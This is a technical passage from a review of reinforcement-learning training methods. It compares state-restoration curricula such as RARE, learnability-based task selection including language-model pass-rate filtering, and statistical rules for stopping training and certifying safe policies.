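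These averages include only agents that reached the goal at all. If two of five agents succeed 90% of the time and the other three never reach the goal, the average under this rule is 0.90, while the average over all five is 0.36. The rule could bias the comparison in either direction. It raises a method's average by leaving out complete failures, but it can also lower the average of a method that turns complete failures into mediocre agents, because those agents are then included. Gros and colleagues report neither the number of trainings nor how many failed for each method, so readers cannot correct for this.

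The RARE experiments also measured performance only from the original start states, so they show that RARE did better on the original task in the harder maps, but not whether the policy became worse from other states. Müller measured performance across the whole map. On Hansen-bigger, the average goal probability over all cells was 7% and 1% for the two ordinary methods and high for the agents with restored states. On Maze, most of his best agents under extended EPR did much better than the ordinary agents away from the direct route.

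### Removing regret

To test whether regret itself helps, Gros and colleagues replaced the estimated regret with 1 − E and left the rest of RARE unchanged. They designed the Maze-extended map for this test. A tight alley connects its bottom cells to the rest of the track, and noise makes the alley dangerous for any policy. Even an optimal policy is therefore less likely to reach the goal from the bottom cells than from elsewhere.

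Go-Explore trained almost evenly over the map but never found a way through the alley. RAREPR without regret found one but kept returning to the bottom cells after there was little left to gain. With regret, it practised there less, but still often enough, according to the paper. The paper also reports that RAREID had significantly higher return and goal probability with regret than without it, but shows no such comparison for RAREPR.

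The experiment shows that regret can help when a map contains a region with a low maximum. The map was built to have such a region, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in other tasks. It also omits the opposite case, a region that is weak because the agent learns slowly there. RARE's estimate would withdraw training from that region too, so removing regret might improve the result. A map with one region of each kind would test whether the estimate can distinguish them.

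### Robots with continuous movement

Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, tested RARE on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with hazards. Positions, speeds and steering commands in these tasks can take any value within a range. Deep Q-learning cannot handle such actions directly because it must compare the Q-values of all available actions, so Scherer used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) instead. SAC, which has a replay buffer and explicitly encourages varied actions, worked with both variants of RARE, but PPO worked only with RAREID.

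In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for driving quickly and close to the edge of a circle of radius 1.5 units. Level 1 adds two walls 1.125 units from the centre, and level 2 adds two more, so the reward draws the robot towards the walls. Scherer ended an episode whenever the robot violated a safety rule, and measured the survival probability, which is the probability of completing an episode without a violation. He used two robots, a simple "point" and a car that is harder to steer, and trained each method with five random seeds.

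The table compares the same learner's average survival probability with and without RARE. In half the experiments, a crash also reduced the agent's reward by 2.5 points.

| Robot and level | Crash penalty | PPO with RAREID | SAC with RAREID | SAC with RAREPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, level 1 | No | Slightly lower | Higher | Higher |
| Car, level 2 | No | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Point, level 1 | No | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
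| Point, level 2 | No | Lower | Much lower | Much lower |
| Car, level 1 | Yes | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Car, level 2 | Yes | Slightly higher | Higher | Lower |
| Point, level 1 | Yes | Lower | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Point, level 2 | Yes | Similar | Lower | Similar |

RARE improved survival in 8 of 12 comparisons without the crash penalty but in only 3 of 12 with it. A penalty already teaches the agent to avoid crashes, which may leave RARE less room to improve survival. But Scherer also trained the agents with the penalty for five million steps instead of one million, so the longer training might explain the difference.

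On level 1 without the penalty, using RARE with PPO slightly lowered the car's average survival probability but reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 0.22 to 0.06. Someone who can train only one agent might accept a slightly lower average for that consistency. With the point robot on level 2, ordinary SAC had an average survival probability of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but both variants of RARE were considerably less safe and less consistent. Scherer had expected RARE to match the ordinary learner wherever that learner already found an excellent policy.

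Three features of the set-up may have limited RARE's success. The first is that its evaluation stages measured return, because the tasks have no single goal to reach. Regret therefore directed training to states where the robot could earn more reward, which in Circle partly means driving faster. Scherer notes that, with small changes, the stages could measure survival probability instead.

The method of choosing the final agent may also have put RARE at a disadvantage. Scherer saved each agent every 50,000 steps and tested the version with the highest training reward. Under RARE, many training episodes begin in archived states, so this reward depends partly on how difficult those states are. The version with the highest reward is therefore not necessarily the one that performs best from the original start state.

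The third feature affects ψ. Gros and colleagues set both of its parameters to 0.2, which in their formula keeps ψ between 0.2 and 0.8. Scherer repeats the formula but sets the parameters to 0.2 and 0.8, which would fix ψ at 0.2 throughout training. His program may treat 0.8 as the upper limit, in which case the setting is harmless.

In the Goal task, the robot drives among scattered hazards to a target, which then moves to a new random place. Scherer had time to run only one seed per method. Under the original reward, RARE with PPO did slightly better than PPO alone on both levels with hazards. But survival probabilities were low, and the final evaluation allowed an error of 0.1, so he treats the advantage as uncertain. With SAC, the results depended on the robot. On level 2, RAREID was slightly better than ordinary SAC for the car, while RAREPR was much worse. For the point robot, ordinary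 SAC clearly beat both.

The Goal task also makes regret harder to estimate. Scherer's archive groups states by the robot's horizontal position, but hazard locations vary between episodes. The same position can be safe in one episode and directly in front of a hazard in another. A good result from the safe arrangement then becomes the best value for both, so the dangerous one appears to have a large regret that training may be unable to reduce.

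### What restoring a state requires

RARE needs a simulator that can return to the middle of an episode. In Racetrack, this only requires setting the car's position and velocity. In MiniGrid, the simulator must also restore the robot's direction, the door and every obstacle.

Safety Gymnasium had no function for restoring a saved state, so Scherer had to change its source code. His version saves the simulated time, the positions and velocities of all joints, the state of the motors, the last control commands and some internal values from which the physics calculation starts. It also saves the layout of the objects and the random seed of the original episode. For the Goal task, he had to switch off the code that moves the target to a new random position after each reset. If any of this were missing, the agent would continue from a slightly different state from the archived one, and the evaluation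 value would be for the wrong state.

A simulator should restore the same state for every run but let what happens next vary. If a Racetrack simulator also restored its random-number generator, the same braking attempts would fail in every run. Because the policy always chooses the same action in the same state during an evaluation stage, all 738 runs would be identical and contain no more information than one. Scherer restores the seed to recreate the layout but leaves the policy's random choices free, so his runs can still differ.

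For systems that cannot jump to a saved state, Gros and colleagues mention a second option, taken from Go-Explore. The agent learns an additional policy for getting from an ordinary start state to the chosen archived state, and normal training continues from there. In principle, this would make RARE possible on a physical robot. But many of the most useful states come just before a likely crash, and the robot would have to reach them at the right speed every time. Neither the RARE paper's experiments nor Scherer's test this option.

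## Success probability as a measure of difficulty

EID gives the most training to start states where the agent fails most often, and RARE favours states where it seems to fail more often than necessary. Other researchers use the success probability p to measure how difficult a task currently is for the agent, and select tasks it solves sometimes but not always. The agent has little left to learn from tasks it always solves, and if the reward depends only on success, it learns nothing from tasks it never solves. A selection of training tasks that changes as the agent improves is called a curriculum.

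### Working backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, which *DSMC Evaluation Stages* avoids because it is so sparse. In the two hardest tasks, a robot arm with seven joints has to fit a ring over a peg, or insert a key into a keyhole and turn it. An untrained arm almost never does either by chance. But if an episode begins with the ring almost at the bottom of the peg, a few random movements may be enough. The method therefore begins at the goal and gradually moves the start states outwards. Each round has four steps:

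1. From the current start states, the robot makes random movements for 50 steps at a time. This produces 10,000 nearby states, and the method picks 200 of them at random.
2. The method adds 100 start states that were useful in earlier rounds, so that the agent does not forget them.
3. The agent trains from these 300 start states for five updates.
4. The method estimates p for each start state from the training episodes and keeps the states where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The next round expands from these "good starts".

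Random actions work better here than random changes to the joint angles, which could place the arm inside the peg. The method needs a simulator that can restore any state, one known goal state, and a task in which random actions can lead from the goal to every start state and back.

With start states drawn uniformly from the whole task, agents reached the goal only about 10% of the time in the ring task and 2% in the key task. These successes came from start states where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final position. With the reverse curriculum, agents also succeeded from many distant start states. The learning curves cover five random seeds per method.

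Two further experiments tested the band from 0.1 to 0.9. In the first, the method expanded from all recent start states instead of only those in the band. Agents learned more slowly than with the band but still did better than with uniform starts, so the gain comes partly from working backwards and partly from the band. In the second, Florensa and colleagues sampled start states from the whole of a simple maze and measured p for each one directly. This improved both the speed of learning and the final result, but needed orders of magnitude more simulation.

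The ordinary method's estimates are very rough because they use no extra runs. Five updates use 250,000 steps, and a failed episode in the arm tasks lasts 500 steps. If most episodes fail, each start state gets fewer than two on average. A single run can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, and both are outside the band, so the method can easily drop a useful start state by chance. Florensa and colleagues still found the estimates good enough.

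### Ranking tasks by p(1 − p)

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) replace the band with a score called learnability, p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that a run produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the largest possible improvement. The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. It equals the variance of the result if success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) selects which levels to train on. A level is one version of the task, such as an arrangement of walls with a start and a goal. In JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor, SFL generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability, trains on them for 50 updates, and then selects again. The robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step, so a 10-metre route takes at least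 100 steps, and the estimate of the success probability p for such a level uses at most 20 successful runs.

The table compares learnability and the band with 1 − p, the quantity that EID uses before adding its constant c.

| Success probability p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | In the band from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes, at the edge |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
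| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes, at the edge |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | No |

A state where the agent always fails has the highest priority under 1 − p and none under the other two rules. Ignoring that state makes sense if no policy could succeed there. Otherwise, the agent has to improve elsewhere until it starts to succeed from this one too. This works in the reverse curriculum because each new start state is only slightly harder than the last. It might not work for the two cells on the easy route of Narrow Alley where one of Meerkamp's agents never moved. The agent succeeded from neighbouring cells, but a rule that favours middling difficulty would have given these two no extra training.

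All three rules give little or no priority to a state with p = 0.99. Its weight is one fiftieth of the weight at p = 0.5 under 1 − p, and about one twenty-fifth under p(1 − p). This makes sense when the goal is to learn quickly, because 100 episodes from such a state contain only one failure on average. But for a vehicle, one crash in a hundred runs could be unacceptable. Raising the priority of nearly solved tasks does not seem to solve this problem. When Rutherford and colleagues moved the peak of their score from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99, SFL performed poorly in JaxNav, and the best peak they tested was at 0.6.

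State restoration may help with these rare failures. The car in the earlier example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering a corridor too fast and then missing two chances to brake, so learnability at the original start state is about 0.001. Once the car has entered too fast and missed the first chance, it crashes one time in ten, so p is 0.9 and learnability is 0.09. With this later state in the archive, the agent would practise the dangerous moment about 90 times as often, relative to other tasks, as it would from the original start state alone.

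Another weakness of learnability is that, in tasks with noise, it can be high even when training cannot improve the policy any further. Rutherford and colleagues consider only tasks where the same actions always have the same result, so outcomes on a level vary only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. But in Racetrack, the car can fail despite perfect decisions. From the middle of the shortcut in Narrow Alley, the best possible policy succeeds 59% of the time, so its learnability there is 0.24, almost the maximum.

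### Results on the hardest levels

Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL in JaxNav with one robot and with four, in Minigrid mazes, and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change between tasks. They compared it with training on random levels and with two other methods, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) and ACCEL, which try to select levels with high regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, so it could not be used in XLand-Minigrid, where the levels come from a fixed database.

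Their main test evaluates each agent on its own worst levels. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%. They then run the agent again on these levels and report the average success rate from the new runs only, which removes the bias caused by selecting the lowest estimates.

In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar success over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and random levels over a wide range of worst-case fractions. SFL also had the highest worst-case success in XLand-Minigrid and in Minigrid, where most methods performed similarly on hand-designed mazes. These are stronger results for safety than a higher average would be. Still, the worst 1% contains 100 levels, so their average could hide a complete failure on one of them. The test is also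 unlikely to find rare failures, because an agent that fails once in a hundred runs has a 90% chance of passing all ten initial runs.

PLR and ACCEL performed worse because their estimates of regret were poor. They used two common approximations:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return achieved so far on a level and subtracts the network's estimates of the return, averaged over the steps of an episode.
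- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which results exceeded the network's predictions, counting steps where they fell short as zero.

Rutherford and colleagues calculated MaxMC and PVL for 2,500 JaxNav levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered also received high scores. As a result, PLR and ACCEL trained mostly on easy levels. The agent's average success on the levels they stored was between 0.84 and 0.97, and average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02. For the levels that SFL selected, average success was 0.59 and average learnability was 0.22.

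Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the network's estimates of the return were unreliable because the robot sees only part of its surroundings. RARE estimates regret in a similar way to MaxMC, but it subtracts a measured result instead of a network's prediction, which avoids this source of error.

On a solvable level without noise, the best possible success probability is 1, so the regret in success probability is 1 − p. Rutherford and colleagues found that ranking only solvable levels by this regret worked as well as SFL in JaxNav with one robot. Ranking by 1 − p did badly when the selection included unsolvable levels, because it gave them the highest priority. EID's rule, also based on 1 − p, shares this weakness.

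Another variant used 1 − p as the score but set it to zero for levels the agent never solved. It matched learnability in JaxNav but did much worse in XLand-Minigrid. Giving equal priority to all levels with p strictly between 0 and 1 was worse than learnability in both tasks but better than the established methods. Most of the gain may therefore come from excluding levels that the agent always or never solves, with a smaller gain from the exact formula.

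SFL's extra runs took little time because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels at once. In JaxNav with one robot, training took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with random levels. In Minigrid, selecting the levels took 2.2 seconds of a 38-second cycle. In JaxNav with four robots, however, training took about 25 hours with SFL and about 18 with ACCEL.

### Pass rates in language-model training

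The same idea is now common in training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each problem corresponds to a start state, and its pass rate (the probability of a correct answer) corresponds to the goal probability.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, no attempt is better than average and the problem contributes nothing to learning. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures at a pass rate of 0.5, but only a 34% chance at 0.05 or 0.95. At 0.99 the chance would be about 8%.

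Many problems have a success probability near zero. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The smaller model failed every attempt on about 34% of the problems and the larger one on about 26%. Since September 2025, the paper has carried a notice that its results may change because of an unresolved issue.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies learnability to this kind of training. At every training step, the method usually takes four times as many candidate problems as it needs, lets the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). The table shows test accuracy with and without LILO, and how many times fewer training steps LILO needed to match the best result without it. VinePPO is a version of PPO that uses many additional attempts to find out which parts of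 an answer helped.

| Algorithm | Training problems | Accuracy without LILO | Accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The additional attempts make each step slower, so training time falls by less than the number of steps. With PPO, a step went from 220 to 280 seconds, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps would take about half the time. With VinePPO, a step took only 2.5% longer, because the algorithm already made so many attempts.

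Foster and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the improvement from one update cannot exceed an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This is only an upper limit, so high learnability does not guarantee progress. As they point out, a question about the result of a coin toss has maximum learnability but teaches the model nothing. When they applied LILO to a model that had already been trained extensively in this way, many problems had high learnability, but the model hardly improved.

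Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, instead select problems whose pass rate falls within a band. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the method adds problems within the band until it has 16 such problems. The model then trains on the attempts already made at those problems. With a band from 0.3 to 0.7, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 26.3% to 30.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 39.6% to 41.8% for one with 7 billion. A narrower band, from 0.4 to 0.6, gave the smaller model 29.9%, but so few problems qualified that training could take longer overall.

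Removing only the easy problems or only the hard ones lowered the average to between 23.8% and 25.9%. Bae and colleagues conclude that training needs a balance of successes and failures. But some of these filters removed only problems the model always failed, or only problems it always solved. The model learns nothing from the correctness reward on such problems, so removing them should do no harm. Differences of one or two points may therefore be due to chance.

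### Whether the error bound matters

Eight or 16 attempts are far too few for a useful guarantee. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimated pass rate at 0.48 for eight attempts and 0.34 for 16, compared with 0.05 for the 738 runs in statistical model checking. Eight failures in a row rule out only pass rates above about 31%.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this affects the choice of problems. They labelled a problem as hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1, then compared the sets of hard problems from independent evaluations. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, 63% to 73% of the problems that appeared in either set appeared in both. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts per problem. Another 218 problems had been set aside because they earned no reward in at least one of five training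 runs, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later test with 128 attempts at each.

These errors are serious if a method excludes problems permanently, but much less so if it estimates the pass rates again at every step. With K attempts, the average value of the estimated learnability is

(K − 1)/K · p(1 − p)

With eight attempts, this is seven eighths of the true value for every problem. The estimates therefore preserve the relative priorities on average, although any single estimate may be far off. A method that repeatedly draws problems in proportion to these estimates gives each problem roughly the right amount of training over time. LILO keeps only the highest-scoring problems, so this is not exactly true for it, but a wrongly rejected problem still gets further chances when selection is repeated.

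A precise estimate matters even less when a method trains on the same attempts it used for selection, as Bae and colleagues do. With 16 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.2 has about a 20% chance of landing in their band from 0.3 to 0.7 by luck. Any group in that band has between 5 and 11 correct attempts, so it still contains successes and failures to compare.

EID and RARE use each estimate for thousands of episodes, so an error can harm training for longer. Even so, EID probably does not need 738 runs per state. At a goal probability of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.01 with 738 runs and 0.04 with 50. With c = 0.2, the state's weight is 0.3, so an error of 0.04 changes its share of training only moderately. RARE needs more accurate estimates because its best earlier values are biased upward.

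SFL provides the most direct evidence on this question. In JaxNav, shortening the test on each level from 2,000 steps to 1,000 slightly lowered final performance, while lengthening it to 4,000 had no benefit. In Minigrid, all three lengths worked about equally well. Testing more levels did improve performance. Rutherford and colleagues used only three random seeds for these comparisons, but the results suggest that it is better to test many tasks roughly than a few precisely.

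In Racetrack, this would mean spreading the evaluation runs more widely. Testing River's 127 archived states with an error of 0.05 takes roughly 94,000 runs. The same number would allow about 184 runs from each of the map's 509 usable cells, with an error of about 0.10. Neither Gros and colleagues nor the earlier Saarland studies compare these two options.

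## Deciding when to stop training

Evaluation stages measure the policy at regular intervals, so their results can also help to decide when training ends. Three different decisions come up, and each needs its own rule:

- Training can stop because the agent no longer improves. A simple rule is to stop when the average goal probability has risen by less than half a percentage point over the last three evaluation stages.
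- Training can stop because the agent meets a safety requirement. The rule is then to stop when the lower confidence bound on the goal probability exceeds a required value in every region.
- Once training is over, someone has to choose one of the saved policies. The rule is to take the policy with the best evaluation result and test it again with fresh runs.

An agent that no longer improves may still be unsafe, and an agent that meets the safety requirement may still be improving.

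### When progress seems to have ended

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* notes that training commonly ends either after a fixed number of episodes or once the expected return reaches a threshold. Like the 2021 conference paper, it uses a fixed number of episodes, so the evaluation results don't affect when training stops. Because expected return is an average, an agent can exceed a threshold on it and still fail from a few start states.

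Stopping when progress levels off has a similar problem, because a level average can hide large changes in individual regions, some of which make the agent less safe. The 2020 paper *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* tracked a "safe rate", which measures how far an agent satisfies given safety properties over specified ranges of inputs. In a task where a robot navigates without a map, the safe rate dropped after many successful training epochs, when the success rate suggested that the agent had solved the task. Training after the learning curve levels off can therefore make an agent less safe, and a rule based only on the success rate would not detect the change.

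Progress can resume after a pause, for example when random actions lead an agent out of a dead end. A rule that stops training when progress stalls cannot distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that has learned all it can. Such a rule is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it does not test whether the agent is safe.

### Returning to an earlier policy

If performance drops during training, the agent can go back to an earlier version of its network and continue from there. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method for simulated robots. It resembles early stopping in supervised learning, which ends training when the error on separate validation data stops falling. Dasagi and colleagues argue that early stopping cannot be applied directly to reinforcement learning, because the agent generates its own training data, which change as the agent changes.

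In their method, the agent trains for 30 episodes and then completes 20 evaluation episodes with its network frozen. The method compares the 20 returns with those of each saved earlier policy and calculates

ρ = (number of pairs in which the current policy's return is higher) / 20²

The quantity ρ comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the results. If two policies are equally good, ρ is about 0.5. If ρ is below 0.1 for any earlier policy, the agent returns to the earlier policy with the lowest ρ.

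Dasagi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with two learning algorithms, DDPG and the more stable TD3. They randomly varied settings such as the learning rate between 50% and 150% of their recommended values. The method improved DDPG in five of the six tasks and did not make TD3 worse. Evaluation steps counted towards the limit of one million steps, whereas the comparisons in the Saarland studies did not account for evaluation.

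The paper's significance threshold of 0.1 is much stricter than a 10% significance level. With 20 episodes each, two equally good policies would produce a ρ below 0.1 less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The agent therefore almost never goes back because of bad luck, but the method misses moderate declines. If returns follow a bell curve, the average return has to fall by about 1.8 standard deviations before the agent is more likely than not to go back.

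The formula would have to change before an evaluation stage could use it with goal probability. It counts only pairs in which the current result is strictly higher, so every tie counts against the current policy. Ties are rare among robot returns, but common when each result is either 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two policies both succeed 90% of the time, ρ is about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the agent would usually go back even though the policy had not become worse. Counting each tie as half a win raises ρ to 0.5 in this case.

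### Requiring every region to pass

To stop on safety grounds, the designer first sets a required goal probability t. After n runs from region i, of which a share p̂ᵢ reach the goal, the lower confidence bound for that region is

p̂ᵢ − √(ln(1/k) / (2n))

where k is the permitted probability of error. This is Hoeffding's inequality for errors in one direction only, so it contains ln(1/k) instead of ln(2/k). With 738 runs and k = 0.05, the margin is 0.045. If t is 0.80, training stops only when at least 624 of the 738 runs reach the goal from every region.

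This rule does not need a smaller k for each region, although accurate estimates for all regions at once would. The policy passes only if every region passes. If the goal probability in one region is below 0.80, that region passes with probability at most 5%, so the policy also passes with probability at most 5%, however many other regions there are.

More regions make it harder for a good policy to pass. If the true goal probability were 0.87 in each of 127 regions, the policy would pass only about one time in 20, because at least one region would probably have an unlucky series of runs. At 0.90, it would pass almost every time. A policy that narrowly fails may therefore need more evaluation runs rather than more training.

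Meerkamp suggests a simpler version of this rule, which stops training when the goal probability is at least 90% from every position. He did not use it in his experiments, and on two of his five maps it would never have stopped training. Even the best possible policy averages 79.8% in the difficult cells of Narrow Alley and 89.2% in those of River, so at least one cell on each map must stay below 90%. A stopping rule with a fixed threshold therefore also needs a maximum number of evaluation stages, after which training ends even if no policy has passed.

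The requirement for stopping should include reaching the goal as well as avoiding unsafe states. In the 2020 experiments with the safe rate, agents had high safe rates early in training, before they had learned their tasks. A rule that only required the agent to avoid unsafe states might stop training at that point.

### Repeated tests

A 5% chance of error is acceptable for one test but not for a long series. Suppose an agent goes through ten evaluation stages and its policy is inadequate at all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate policy, the chance of at least one false pass is

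1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Training stops at the first pass, so one lucky stage is enough to end it with an unsafe policy.

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the ten stages then has a 0.5% chance of a false pass, and the total cannot exceed 5% by the union bound, applied here to evaluation stages instead of states. In the example with t = 0.80, this raises the number of successes needed in each region only slightly, from 624 to 635 out of 738.

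Dividing the permitted error equally can be wasteful. For the transition probabilities of an unknown MDP, Meggendorfer and colleagues show that knowledge of the model lets us assign less of this error, or none, to some transitions. A designer could likewise skip the formal test at early evaluation stages, when the agent has almost no chance of passing. If only the last five of ten stages are tested, each can have a 1% error probability, and each region needs 632 successes. The designer has to choose these stages before seeing any results.

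If the number of stages is unknown in advance, stage j can have an error probability of 0.05 / (j(j + 1)). This gives 2.5% at the first stage, about 0.8% at the second and 0.4% at the third. The sum stays below 5% however long training continues. By the tenth stage, each region needs 644 successes.

Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious that the uncorrected rule's actual error rate would be below 40%. For a region with a true goal probability of exactly 0.80, the chance of 624 or more successes is only about 0.1%, or roughly 1% over ten stages. An exact binomial bound has an error rate much closer to the permitted 5%, so it needs the correction more.

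Dividing the error probability among the policies solves the problem of testing many of them. Checking a single policy after every run requires a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each run, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. One can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, and the latest interval is still valid.

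One way to construct a confidence sequence is to calculate, after s successes and v failures, the following quantity for every possible goal probability q:

D(q) = (s + v + 1)! / (s! · v!) · q^s · (1 − q)^v

D(q) compares how well q explains the results with how well all the values between 0 and 1 explain them on average. The interval contains every q for which D(q) is at least 0.05. If q is the true goal probability, the chance that D(q) ever falls below 0.05 is at most 5%, no matter how many runs there are.

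This freedom makes the intervals wider. If half of 738 runs succeed, the interval extends about 0.064 to either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.037 for an exact interval with a fixed number of runs. In clear cases, however, a confidence sequence needs far fewer runs. If every run from a region succeeds, the lower end of the interval rises above 0.80 after 29 runs. An evaluation stage could leave such regions early and use most of its runs on the doubtful ones. Because the policy is different at each stage, the limit for D(q) with ten stages would be 0.005 instead of 0.05.

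### Choosing among saved policies

Choosing the policy with the highest evaluation result favours policies that scored well by chance, so the chosen policy is probably worse than its result suggests. If ten saved policies each have one weak region with a true goal probability of 0.60, the highest of the ten estimates for this region averages 0.63 with 738 runs per region and 0.71 with 50.

The size of this error depends on how the designer compares agents. Meerkamp criticises an earlier Racetrack study for saving the network with the highest average return over 100 training episodes, because many of those episodes might have started close to the goal by chance. He admits that his own method, which selects the agent with the highest average goal probability over the whole map, also tends to pick the luckiest of several similar agents.

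With this many runs, though, luck has little influence on the average. On Maze, at an average goal probability of 93%, the standard error is about 0.04 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good policies would appear only about 0.1 points better than it is. With an average over only 100 episodes, the standard error would be about 2.6 points.

The greater problem with Meerkamp's choice is that the version with the best average may perform very badly in one region. The Narrow Alley agent that never moved from two cells is an example. It would have come last in a ranking by worst-region success, so if the same training had produced a version without this fault, that version would have ranked higher.

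Fresh runs remove the bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates validation, which guides choices during development, from a final evaluation of the frozen method. The final evaluation should use held-out scenarios as well as new random seeds. For example, engineers who tuned a method on one pattern of rush-hour traffic should also test it on other patterns. In Racetrack, new runs from the same cells are enough because each cell has only one start state. In MiniGrid, the final test also needs new arrangements of obstacles because the chosen policy may do unusually well on those in the earlier tests.

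*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Philip Thomas and others, 2019) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which build this separation into the learning method. The designer specifies which behaviour is undesirable and how often the algorithm may return a solution that shows it. The algorithm then uses one part of its data to search for a good candidate that is predicted to be safe, and the other part to test the candidate's safety with a confidence bound. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the best candidate so far. Meerkamp's 90% rule would need this result on Narrow Alley and River.

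A Seldonian algorithm works with existing data, so it has to set aside some of its training data for the safety test. An agent with a simulator can produce new test runs whenever it needs them. But even with new runs, testing a second policy after the first fails gives a second chance of a false pass. If the designer allows up to three attempts, setting the error probability of each test to a third of 5% keeps the overall chance of a false pass at or below 5%.

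The designer can get a valid bound without fresh runs if the error probability is already divided among ten evaluation stages. All ten policies' lower bounds on worst-region success then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the bound for the chosen policy is valid however the designer made the choice. The estimate of that policy's worst-region success is still likely to be too high.

### Adjusting a safety constraint during learning

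Test results can also change what the agent learns to maximise. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) let the agent pursue reward only while it is confident that it meets a safety requirement. For example, it may need at least 98% confidence that the probability of an episode satisfying a safety rule is at least 85%. The 85% allows for chance events in the task, and the 98% allows for the limited number of episodes observed.

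The method calculates the confidence using Bayesian model checking, which describes what is known about a probability as a distribution over its possible values. At first, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s episodes that satisfy the rule and v that violate it, the distribution is the Beta distribution D(q) from the confidence sequence. The confidence c is the share of the area under this curve to the right of q = 0.85. With no violations, 24 satisfying episodes are enough for c to reach 98%.

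The confidence then determines λ, the weight given to the return:

λ = max(0, c − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98)

Safety has weight 1 − λ. While confidence is below 98%, λ is zero and the agent learns only to reduce violations. The table shows how quickly this changes after 100 episodes.

| Episodes that satisfy the rule | Confidence | Weight of return (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 97.5% | 0 |
| 93 | 98.9% | 0.45 |
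| 94 | 99.6% | 0.79 |
| 95 | 99.9% | 0.93 |

The learning algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), repeats four steps:

1. It makes 20 copies of the policy network and adds small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Each copy completes one episode. SNES records its return, the number of steps that violated the rule, and whether the whole episode satisfied the requirement.
3. SNES updates s and v, and calculates the confidence and λ.
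4. It moves the original network towards the changes that led to high returns, in proportion to λ, and away from those that led to many violations, in proportion to 1 − λ.

The third step of the published pseudocode probably contains a mistake. It adds 20 − s to the number of violations after each round, but s is the total since training began, so that count can become negative in the second round. The step was presumably meant to add only the violations from the current round.

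Belzner and Wirsing tested SNES on two small tasks, training five times on each. In Particle Dance, the agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as possible, but may come too close only a limited number of times. The share of episodes that stayed within this limit settled just above the required 85%. Every 1,000 episodes, they also froze the policy and tested it in up to 1,000 separate runs. The confidence from these tests rose during training, but Belzner and Wirsing note that SNES may still produce policies that violate the requirement.

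In Obstacle Run, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid while avoiding a randomly moving obstacle. The agents easily exceeded the required 90%, because the fastest route also leaves the least time for a collision. Safety and reward hardly conflict in this task, so it is a weak test of a method for balancing them.

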